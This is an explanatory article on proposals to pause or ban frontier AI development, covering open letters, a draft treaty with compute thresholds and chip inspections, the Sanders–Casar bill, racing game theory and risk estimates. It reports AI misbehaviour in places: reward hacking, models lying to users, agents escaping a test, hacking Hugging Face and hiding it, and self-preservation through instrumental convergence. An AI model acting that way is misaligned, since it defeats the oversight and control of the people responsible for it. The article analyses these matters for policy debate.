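# Calls for a government pause on AI development, and the claim that AI is an exception among technologies

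## What does a call for a government pause ask for?

A government pause on AI development is a halt on building the most capable AI systems, imposed by one state or by several through a treaty. The idea reached a wide public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Researchers, campaigners and, since September 2026, members of the United States Congress have written their own versions. Few of these people dislike technology in general. The letter's signatories looked forward to a long "AI summer" in which people would enjoy the systems that already existed. Representative Greg Casar, one of the two sponsors of the bill now before Congress, spoke of medical breakthroughs when he presented it, as Roll Call reported in *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by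 Casar, Sanders* (2026).

All these proposals apply to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time and the work of building their successors. They don't cover spam filters or chess programs. The proposals differ considerably over who should impose the pause, what would stop and what would allow work to resume. Some of these differences depend on a single word.

### How developers train a frontier model

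A frontier model is a very large calculation that takes in text, images or instructions and produces an answer or an action. The output depends on the model weights, the hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers that make up a trained model. These numbers come from a training run, the computation in which a model acquires its abilities from data and feedback, and nobody chooses them by hand. The weights start out close to random. The model predicts the next fragment of a text, and a program compares the prediction with the real text and shifts every weight very slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Developers repeat this over trillions of fragments. Then they give the model tasks, such as answering a question or repairing software, score the results, and use a similar procedure to reinforce whatever scored well.

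Scher, Abecassis and colleagues stress in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that engineers using this training method have no lines of code to debug when a model misbehaves, and cannot edit the weights to give it a particular goal. Researchers can sometimes link a feature of the weights to a certain kind of input, but they don't understand most of how the model works. Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants the race to superintelligence to stop, so they have a side in this dispute, but their account of training is the standard one.

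A trained model's weights are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Each use, called inference, takes a tiny fraction of the computing power used for training. A halt on training would therefore leave existing models in use, which is what most advocates want, but it would not prevent the use of any dangerous model that already exists.

Training on the largest scale is harder to hide. Engineers measure its size in operations (single additions or multiplications), often abbreviated FLOP. A run of 10²⁵ operations (a one followed by 25 zeros) would keep a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second busy for about 317 years. Ten thousand such chips at full speed would finish in under two weeks. This is why lawmakers who want a threshold tend to count operations, and people who want to enforce one tend to look for chips.

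Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Training does not guarantee alignment, because a model that finds a trick for passing the test can score as well as one that does the work. Scher and colleagues list this behavior, known as reward hacking, among the faults of current models, along with lying to users despite developers' best efforts to prevent it. Loss of control is more serious. It means that people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system that acts against their interests.

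That fear is mainly about superintelligence, AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The step below it is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a system that performs at human level across all cognitive domains. AGI could lead to superintelligence through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors with little or no human involvement. There is no agreed test for when a system has become either one, which makes it harder to write laws about them.

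### Pause, prohibition and pacing

A pause is a temporary halt to a defined kind of AI development, with a date or a condition for ending it. A prohibition has no set end, though it may include conditions under which a government could lift it. Pacing means slowing development through waiting periods and safety checkpoints without stopping it. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, urged this approach in September 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders, Casar's partner in the bill, thinks pacing is not enough. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) quotes his statement that when you are racing towards a cliff, "you don't just ease up on the gas ..."

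In practice, the labels "pause" and "prohibition" overlap. A pause lasts as long as a prohibition if nobody can meet the condition for ending it. A prohibition can also turn out to be temporary, if it has conditions and somebody meets them. It therefore helps to look at the conditions for ending a halt before looking at its label.

Four texts cover most of what people have asked for. The oldest is the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter. In October 2025 the institute published a much shorter appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Scher and colleagues then drafted a treaty, which appeared in the 2026 proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Sanders and Casar's bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, followed in September 2026. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* sets out the bill's main terms.

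| | Future of Life Institute, letter of 2023 | Future of Life Institute, Statement of 2025 | Scher and colleagues, draft treaty | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, mainly as in The Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who imposes the halt | The laboratories; governments if the laboratories fail to act quickly | Nobody named | A coalition of states under the United States and China | Congress, then a new federal department |
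| What stops | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Development of superintelligence | Large training runs, and research that leads towards superintelligence or would defeat verification | For good: superintelligence. For a time: training, modifying or fine-tuning advanced AI, and deploying unreleased systems |
| Threshold | GPT-4, with no unit of measurement | A description: AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | Ban above 10²⁴ operations; approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Pause: 10²⁵ operations. Ban: a description of capabilities |
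| What ends it | The passing of at least six months | Broad scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public buy-in | Proven alignment methods, controls on misuse, a monitored global project; perhaps decades | Pause: a fully staffed department with safety rules in place. Ban: no end |
| Enforcement | A public and verifiable pause, no penalties | None | Chip tracking, inspections, sanctions, disruption of a violator's project | Prison, fines, forfeiture, dissolution of companies |

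### From six months to an open-ended ban

The signatories of the 2023 letter first asked every key AI developer to pause for six months, publicly and verifiably. In a single sentence, they asked governments to step in if the developers did not. By early May 2023 the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook, and Elon Musk. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, and outside auditors were to check that systems built under them were safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", a standard taken from criminal law. The signatories said they were not calling for a pause on AI development in general, and they cited other technologies that society had halted before.

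That was a lot to do in six months. The letter also asked policymakers to start work in parallel on new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic content, liability for harm, and public funding for safety research. Its threshold for the pause was unclear. It covered systems "more powerful" than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, but did not specify whether that meant the number of operations in training, test scores or something else. No government or leading laboratory adopted the six-month pause. Developers went on to train far stronger models, and by late 2026 GPT-4 was well behind the frontier.

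The Statement of 2025 calls for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence until two conditions hold: broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. It sets neither a deadline nor a yardstick. By the institute's count, more than 71,000 people have signed it. The organisers kept it to one short sentence so that people who agree on little else could sign, because they wanted to make it common knowledge how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence.

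Nobody could enforce the Statement as it stands. It leaves unclear who counts as a scientist, how many dissenters a broad consensus allows, and whether public buy-in means an opinion poll or a vote. A bigger gap is that it covers only superintelligence, so a company could train one stronger system after another until some model crossed a threshold that nobody can locate in advance. Scher and colleagues argue that the field has no reliable way to predict when a system will develop a dangerous capability, so a workable ban has to apply well before superintelligence and be based on something an inspector can count.

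### A treaty with inspectors

Their draft is meant to show what the Statement's prohibition could look like in practice. The United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council, with other states joining over time. The authors think both countries must take part, and eventually all others. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by the two countries alone might gain perhaps a couple of years.

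The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, the Strict Threshold. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and anyone could train freely below 10²². The upper limit is below what some existing models took to train. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that works through problems step by step, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using both, but nobody could legally train another model with that many operations.

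Neither power would trust the other to comply, so most of the design concerns verification. Frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which come from a supply chain with few links and which inspectors can find. Intelligence and police agencies would first locate existing chips using supply records, mandatory reports, power consumption, whistleblowers and inspections of suspect sites. The coalition would track new chips as they leave the factories. Any group of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. (The H100 is a data-centre chip from Nvidia; sixteen of them cost about half a million dollars in 2025.) Inspectors there would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. They would need physical access to the machines at first, but tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might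 later do part of the work.

A rough calculation shows how the limit of 16 fits the thresholds. An H100 performs on the order of 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed, so sixteen of them would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, but only about a week to reach 10²². Someone with a permitted cluster could therefore secretly complete runs that require approval, but a forbidden run would take years.

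This reassurance is temporary, though. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which better algorithms cut the operations needed to train a model of a given capability to a third every year. If the trend holds, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations today will take 10²⁴ in about two years and 10²² in a little over six, when computers in a basement would be enough. A single invention can also bring a large saving at once. One estimate credits the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with a 7.2-fold reduction. Eventually ordinary consumer computers would become dangerous, and Scher and colleagues do not want anyone to monitor those.

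So the treaty would also restrict research, which its proponents concede is "normally a bad idea". The ban would cover a part of machine learning that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skill to do. Governments would check for banned research by interviewing researchers, running whistleblower programmes and gathering intelligence. Inspectors would confirm that the medium-sized training runs use only approved methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm would be a sign that someone had broken the research rules. Self-driving cars and other specialised applications would be exempt.

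The coalition would use export controls on chips and the machines that make them against states that stay outside it. It would respond to violators first with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project. That wording could cover sabotage or military force.

The paper answers several objections to these measures, with mixed success. One is that an authoritarian government would want central control of computing and files on researchers. The paper grants this danger but argues that the present course is worse, because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. This argument weighs a fairly certain harm against a forecast, so it will persuade people who already expect superintelligence within years, but few others. Another objection concerns breakout time, the interval between a country's decision to quit the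 treaty and its first forbidden system. That interval could be short if the chips are still in their racks. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might extend it to a decade or more, but would also end most of the permitted uses, which the paper's proposal preserves.

Lifting the restrictions would require something like a years-long record of solving alignment problems, a consensus that the methods work on superintelligence, and a single development project under global monitoring. Scher and colleagues believe the scheme would have been technically sufficient if states had adopted it when the paper was written, and that each year of delay makes it harder. They say the political will does not exist, and propose starting with transparency measures and building up from there.

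### What the Sanders–Casar bill would do

Sanders, an independent, and Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, proposed national legislation. Sanders introduced the bill in the Senate on 23 September 2026 as S. 5493, and Casar introduced it in the House a day later as H.R. 10538. The bill combines a permanent prohibition with a pause.

The pause would begin immediately and apply to advanced AI systems, generally those trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. This is ten times the treaty's Strict Threshold, so the pause would not cover models the size of DeepSeek-R1. While it lasted, developers could not train or modify covered systems, fine-tune them (adapt a finished model through further training), or deploy any they had not yet released. The head of the new department would adjust the threshold every year, which partly addresses the problem that algorithms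 keep improving.

The pause would end, and development could resume under licence, once a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had been created, fully staffed and had set its safety rules. This condition is quite different from the treaty's because it depends on the progress of a bureaucracy rather than of alignment research. A president who liked the pause could prolong it by delaying the hiring, while one who hated it could end it early by filling the posts quickly and approving weak rules. The safety of resumed development would then depend on the quality of those rules.

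Stan reports that after the pause, a company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would also have to submit a plan before starting development and get final approval before releasing the result to the public. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, adds that the department would monitor frontier systems at every stage, with help from an advisory board of experts, and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as subverting shutdown commands. According to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, from Tom's Guide, officials could order a company to disconnect a system from the internet, change it or disable it.

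### "Match or exceed", or just "exceeds"

The prohibition depends on the definition of artificial superintelligence, and the sponsors changed their wording within three weeks. The summary released with their first announcement, on 3 September, included any system with capabilities that "match or exceed" those of humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level. Their press release of 23 September, which Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes an AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". Stan, who reports from the text of the bill, also describes a system that beats humans in most domains or tasks. Both later accounts require a system to outperform humans, not just match them, and to do so in most domains rather than a broad range. Neither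 mentions easy modification.

GPT-6 Astra is a good test case because OpenAI began to release it on the day of the first announcement. If Astra were AGI, performing at human level across all cognitive domains, it would match humans and so would have been an illegal superintelligence under the early wording on the day it came out. It could also meet that definition without being AGI, because a model can cover a broad range of domains, though not all of them, and still fail at many things that people find easy.

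Under the later wording, parity is no longer enough. A prosecutor would have to show that Astra outperforms people in most domains, which requires an agreed list of domains and a decision about which people to compare it with. A leading model of 2026 outperforms the average adult on a long list of written tasks, but it outperforms the best specialist in each field on far fewer. None of the published summaries specifies the comparison group. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* argues that computers have beaten people at specialised tasks for decades, and that regulators would have to decide when the spread of such victories becomes unacceptable.

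If Astra is only an advanced AI system (its training very probably took more than 10²⁵ operations), OpenAI could keep selling it during the pause but could not improve it. If it is a superintelligence, nobody may develop or deploy it, and the department's duties include supervising its destruction. Under the early wording, a law meant for a future technology could have forced the recall of a current product. The change to "exceeds" was sensible and brings the ban closer to what most people mean by superintelligence.

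The ban also covers systems outside the headline definition if they can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Casar drew attention to a further ban, on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists three of these: the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement in particular, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

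Models already in use have the capacity to deceive humans, if that phrase is taken literally. In July 2026 more than a thousand OpenAI agents broke out of a test, hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, and tried to hide what they were doing, as Axios reports in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The Standard and Tom's Guide write that the bill would "restrict" systems of this kind, which may mean something milder than a ban. If it means a ban, the precursor list could take more current products off the market than either version of the main definition.

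### Penalties and prospects

The sponsors compare the penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Company decision-makers, and individuals acting on their own, could go to prison for up to 20 years if they recklessly broke certain provisions. Others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. Companies could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains this as a legal action that forces a firm to dissolve, give up its charter and permanently stop doing business. The government could also seize the intellectual property and other assets involved in a violation.

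An American law cannot stop a laboratory in Shenzhen, so the sponsors' bill would make it United States policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use export controls to the same end. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, object to a mandatory pause at home before such an agreement exists.

*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press report that ran in the Los Angeles Times, gave the bill long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. Some employees at AI companies endorsed it, including a researcher on OpenAI's safety team. Other advocates of AI safety were more hesitant. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

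Democrats took control of both the House and the Senate in the midterm elections of 3 November. A day later Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, one of the bill's original backers, called for the party to put a pause and a ban on superintelligence at the top of its agenda, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. Many Americans voted against AI data centres that day, but largely over electricity bills and noise, so the election result should not be read as a vote for a pause. Two prominent Democrats, the governors of Maryland and California, had also proposed narrower measures of their own in September.

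Both versions of the bill were still in committee after the election, and bills that have not passed lapse when a Congress ends. Sanders has said he will revive his when the next Congress convenes in January 2027. The committee chairs will be friendlier then, but Donald Trump will still be president and can veto the bill. Trump told the United Nations in September that, on superintelligence, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in", and one of his executive orders rules out requiring companies to get a license before they release new models. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so Sanders would need Republican votes as well as the united support of his own party. He has some allies on the right. In mid-September he attended a conference on AI with several Republicans, including Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser who is not a member of Congress.

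## Why do advocates want governments to stop frontier AI development?

On the day he announced his bill, Sanders (2026), in *Pause AI Development NOW*, argued that the heads of the AI companies admit they are losing control of their technology, and that society should not let them make it even more advanced. Three weeks later Andrea Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, an essay for TIME, urged governments to act now and not wait for another warning shot. Miotti's nonprofit, ControlAI, campaigns for a worldwide ban on superintelligence. The case that he, Sanders and most other advocates make has five premises:

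1. Developers may soon build AI systems that surpass human ability at nearly every cognitive task.
2. Nobody can yet show that such systems would stay under human control.
3. If people lost control, they might never get it back, and everyone could die.
4. Competition keeps developers from waiting until they know how to prevent this.
5. Only governments can make all of them stop.

Advocates conclude that governments should halt frontier AI development until somebody can show that people would stay in control. You could accept all five premises and still disagree if you thought the benefits of going ahead were worth the risk. So the case also depends on a judgement about what would be lost by delaying.

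### Where the critics disagree

Advocates can quote people who build AI on how soon superintelligence might arrive. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that "superintelligence is arriving", according to Common Dreams. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, examined Anthropic's internal data that autumn. It estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of the speedup to AI itself, as WPXI reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This evidence is suggestive, but Wang has a product to sell, and faster progress on well-specified tasks might not lead to superintelligence.

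Some critics reject the idea that superintelligence is near. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein wrote that "there is no risk superintelligence is coming". Sriram Krishnan, who has advised the Trump White House on AI, has said he does not expect even AGI soon. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, points out in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that people with this view have little to fear from a ban on superintelligence alone, because it would barely affect anyone for years. They have more reason to oppose the pause in Sanders's bill, which would apply whether or not superintelligence is close.

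The evidence that nobody can guarantee control of AI comes largely from the industry. Sanders quotes Amodei, who said in January that AI systems are "unpredictable and difficult to control". Sanders also quotes a July warning from more than 1,000 scientists at top AI companies that capabilities might grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. Miotti goes further in Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, arguing that no technical solution is in sight because capabilities are growing much faster than research into controlling them.

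Amodei disagrees. He believes AI can be built safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Much of this dispute is about the burden of proof. Advocates want developers to demonstrate safety before they build, while Amodei is willing to continue, more slowly and with more testing, before the question is settled. Mowshowitz, who signed the Statement on Superintelligence, doubts that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe. If he is right, a government that insisted on proof would never lift its ban. He thinks the realistic goal is to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

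Advocates don't want to wait for clearer evidence because they think the first serious failure could be impossible to recover from. Lord Hunt, a member of Britain's House of Lords, cites a December 2025 report by the UK's AI Security Institute that describes a worst case of "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control" (Hunt, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*). A reply to Miotti, Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, dismisses the takeover scenario as a science fiction trope. It recommends treating AI like railways, aviation or nuclear energy, with government standards and independent experts who test the more powerful systems. That approach depends on regulators learning from accidents, and advocates doubt regulators would get the chance. The reply also argues that AI is more likely to save humanity than to destroy it, for example by helping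 to design a universal vaccine. That is a good reason to consider the harm delay could cause, but a vaccine would not help people regain control of an AI system.

Other critics see some danger but would leave the companies to restrain themselves. Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic and several other leading developers have signed an agreement with Trump to police their own models. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worked on AI in the Trump White House, is more worried about governments. In Mowshowitz's account, Ball thinks a ban could only work through a global organisation with essentially unchecked power, which would be worse than no ban. Mowshowitz replies that there must be other options but does not describe one in detail.

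### A game with two developers

Game theory can make the claim about competition more precise. Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. The invented numbers below show how much each developer values each outcome, with A's value first.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by slowing and 2 by racing. Racing is better for A whatever B does, which makes it a dominant strategy. The same is true for B. So both race and get 2, although both would get 3 if they slowed together. Promising each other to slow down doesn't help, because each gains by breaking the promise. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

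If a government imposes a penalty of 2 for racing, a lone racer gets 4 − 2 = 2, less than the 3 for slowing alongside the other developer. If both race, each gets 2 − 2 = 0, less than the 1 for slowing alone. Slowing is now the dominant strategy, so neither developer has to trust the other. Racing was better by only 1, so any penalty above 1 is enough if the government catches every racer. If it catches only some, the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection must exceed 1. A penalty of 2 therefore fails if racers have at least a 50% chance of escaping detection. This is why the draft treaty devotes so much space to inspections.

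The game changes if winning alone is worth less than 3, perhaps because the winner expects to have trouble controlling what it built. Say it is worth 2.5. A now does best by slowing if B slows (3 against 2.5) and by racing if B races (2 against 1). This is an assurance game. Both slowing and both racing are stable outcomes, and which one the developers reach depends on what they expect of each other. If A believes that B will slow with probability q, slowing is worth 3q + (1 − q), or 1 + 2q, on average. Racing is worth 2.5q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + 0.5q. A should slow if q is above two thirds. Neither developer needs the threat of a penalty to slow, but each needs fairly strong evidence that the other will, which inspectors could provide.

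A developer who fully agrees with Miotti would see nothing to gain from racing. If any superintelligence kills everyone regardless of who builds it, every outcome except both developers slowing is worth 0. So competition pushes developers to race only if they doubt the danger or think they would handle it better than their rivals. But one such developer is enough to cause a race. If B still values winning alone at 4, B will race whatever A does. A will see that and may race too, even if A would happily have kept to a deal.

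Hunt reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said at Davos in January 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries also paused. Someone in an assurance game would say this, but a person can also make such a conditional promise without giving anything up.

States face the same choices, with no authority above them to impose the penalty. A commentary published by RUSI, a London defence institute, argues that no state has an interest in anyone developing a technology that nobody can control. If governments believe this, they are in an assurance game, and good verification might be enough. A government that sees superintelligence as a route to military dominance is in a prisoner's dilemma, and other states would have to penalise racing themselves, through sanctions or export controls. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti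 calls for the United States and its allies to begin with bilateral agreements and to deter anyone who goes ahead. For now the United States is an obstacle to this plan. Aguirre (2026) noted in *Statement* that Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI when world leaders met at the UN in September.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

The model leaves out a lot, including that real developers make this choice repeatedly, can watch each other to some extent, and can slow down a little without stopping. Anthropic's behaviour in 2026 is a useful check on the model.

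In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards that each would require. If the company could not put the safeguards in place in time, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to the original text, which PC Gamer quoted in *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of the policy, which it calls a voluntary framework. The new version does not include that commitment.

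Anthropic's main reason for changing its policy closely matches the game. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do, and that Anthropic expected to fall behind if it slowed down alone. Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, quotes the company's warning that in that case "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". In the table, this is the payoff of 1 that a developer gets for slowing while its rival races. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*. The company also blamed a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Amodei and the board approved the new policy unanimously. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops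 Flagship Safety Pledge* summarises it as a commitment to match or surpass competitors' safety efforts, which is a much lower bar if those competitors do little.

Anthropic's explanation does not establish its motive, because a company that wanted to race for the money would have given the same explanation as one that regretted having to. Readers discussing *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong also disagreed over whether the old policy had ever committed Anthropic to stop if its competitors did not. The episode is stronger evidence for the narrower claim that a company can withdraw a voluntary promise whenever it likes. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

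Meta and OpenAI have made similar promises. In an August letter, Senator Bernie Sanders told the heads of all three companies to "stand by your words" and pause. His office's press release the following month, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, again quoted Anthropic's 2023 promise. It did not mention that Anthropic had dropped the promise six months earlier, a fact that would have helped the senator's case.

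Anthropic has since slowed down anyway, though no law required it to. On 30 November Amodei announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models and put off the first stage of training its next one from November to January. It will also wait 14 days before using newly trained AI to research future models. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the training delay. He called the six-week delay "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Anthropic's shares rose almost 16 per cent that day, which suggests that investors did not object.

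Competition still leaves room for short delays. A company with a lead of a few months can delay by six weeks and stay near the front, while a two-year pause would put it behind everyone, including the Chinese developers. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build AI first. Yet he also wants the training or deployment of models past certain capability thresholds blocked unless safety has improved to match. He has evidently concluded that voluntary restraint by one company won't be enough.

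### Reasons that do not depend on extinction

People can want a pause without expecting extinction. One common reason is that the public has not consented to AI development. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, complained that nobody developing these systems had asked humanity whether this was OK. The institute's Statement makes public support a separate condition. Taken literally, it would hold back even a superintelligence that every scientist considered safe if the public did not want it.

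One reader of Mowshowitz's blog asked whether any technology, from fire to the cellphone, had ever met this demand for consent. Probably none has. Advocates could answer that superintelligence would affect people who never chose to use it, but cars and chemical plants do too, and nobody voted on those. The demand is much more persuasive if the stakes are unusually high, so it depends on the premises about danger more than it first appears to.

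Some advocates also worry about concentrated power. Sanders writes that the future of humanity cannot be left to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". He made a similar complaint in March, when he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a halt to new AI data centres and called for democratic oversight, according to his office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. Prescod-Weinstein, who does not believe in superintelligence, thinks the risk comes from the people who own the software.

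A halt on training may not be the right response to concerns about power. Governments and companies could still use existing AI for mass surveillance and to manipulate opinion during a pause. A pause could even entrench the leading companies, because newcomers could not legally train competing models. People who worry mainly about power may get more from antitrust law or limits on surveillance.

Another reason is job loss. Sanders does not mention jobs in his September post, but in a Fox News column he predicted that AI and robotics would quite likely eliminate tens of millions of American jobs over the next decade (Sanders, in *Yes, we must hit the pause button on AI*). Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) reports that in the Senate on 2 December he spoke of threats to millions of jobs and to privacy, children and democratic institutions. A pause would only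 partly address the job losses he forecasts, since employers could keep finding new uses for existing models.

A pause would give workers and governments time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Axios that delaying superintelligence would give society longer to prepare and to solve the problems it brings. Thomas Larsen, who wrote an essay on the subject with Kokotajlo and four others, would like development to take perhaps a decade instead of a single year (Axios' *First look* (2026)). Slower development could serve this purpose as well as a complete stop.

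### Estimates of extinction risk and opinion polls

Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on AI safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, believes there is about a 50 per cent chance that "we all die" because of the development of smarter-than-human AI (*We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, 2026). Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has estimated a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI wipes out humanity.

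These are personal judgements, and nobody can check them against past cases as an insurer can with a forecast of house fires. The two men may also be answering different questions. A researcher could estimate the risk assuming companies carry on as they are, or allow for the chance that governments step in, which would normally give a lower figure. Limiting the estimate to a set period would lower it further. Two individuals also cannot represent the field, because a researcher who expects disaster has more reason to publish a number than a colleague who doesn't.

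Vaguer claims are even harder to use. According to Miotti, Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, said that the developers of superintelligence think it could kill everyone before the end of the decade. People who put the risk at 1 per cent and people who put it at 90 per cent could both agree with that.

Opinion polls have a similar problem. Campaigners most often cite a national American poll that the Future of Life Institute released with its Statement in October 2025. Sixty-four per cent of respondents said that developers should not build superintelligence until there is scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, 73 per cent supported robust regulation, and 5 per cent supported the current state of unregulated development. The institute's announcement gives these percentages without the sample size or the exact questions. The institute was also campaigning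 for the policy that most respondents favoured, which is a reason to want a second poll from somebody with no stake in the answer, though it doesn't make the results false.

The 64 per cent agreed to a condition, which people tend to accept. Someone who expects scientists to settle the matter in three years and someone who expects them never to settle it could both say yes, although the first wants a short delay and the second in effect wants a permanent ban. The figure might well have been lower if the question had mentioned lost medical advances or China.

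Max Tegmark, the institute's president, summed up the poll by saying "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted the 5 per cent who liked the status quo from 100. That would count everyone who was undecided or only wanted somewhat stricter rules as an opponent of the race. At least 31 per cent of those polled are in his 95 per cent but did not say that superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement.

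Sanders cited more polling in an October essay for The Atlantic, which the Ukrainian outlet Інше ТВ summarised in *Злиття з машинами вже триває* (2026). He wrote that 91 per cent of Americans think AI needs safeguards, 74 per cent distrust the heads of AI companies, and 73 per cent fear the technology could threaten humanity's survival. But people can fear that outcome while thinking it unlikely, and they can want safeguards without wanting a pause, as Amodei does.

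## In what ways is AI said to differ in kind from earlier technologies?

Every technology is new in some way, so advocates of a pause need more than novelty to justify an exception for AI. A useful test starts from how people made earlier technologies safe, which was mostly by learning from failures. When a car crashes, investigators find the fault and manufacturers fix it in the next model. This works because five things are true of cars. A car doesn't hide its faults from investigators. Engineers understand it well enough to find out what went wrong. A crash leaves nearly everyone in society alive to learn from it. Human engineers take years to design the next model, so they have time to apply what they learned. And manufacturers depend on workers and customers, who can also vote for politicians willing to order a recall.

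On this test, a technology differs in kind if it breaks one of these assumptions so badly that people can no longer learn from their mistakes. It differs only in degree if they can still learn, but more slowly or with greater harm.

### Tools have no goals of their own

The Oxford Internet Institute's *AI is not an agent* quotes and rejects the historian Yuval Harari's claim that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent". Much of this dispute is about the word "agent". The important question for safety is whether a system chooses its actions to bring about some result, and looks for another way when something blocks it. A chess program already does this within its game, and doesn't need to be conscious to do so. It becomes a worry when a system does this in the real world, where people might block it by switching it off.

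Stuart Russell, the textbook author who signed the 2023 letter, explains the problem by saying, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." Staying switched on and gaining resources help with almost any goal, so a system might pursue both even if nobody asked it to. Researchers call the general idea instrumental convergence.

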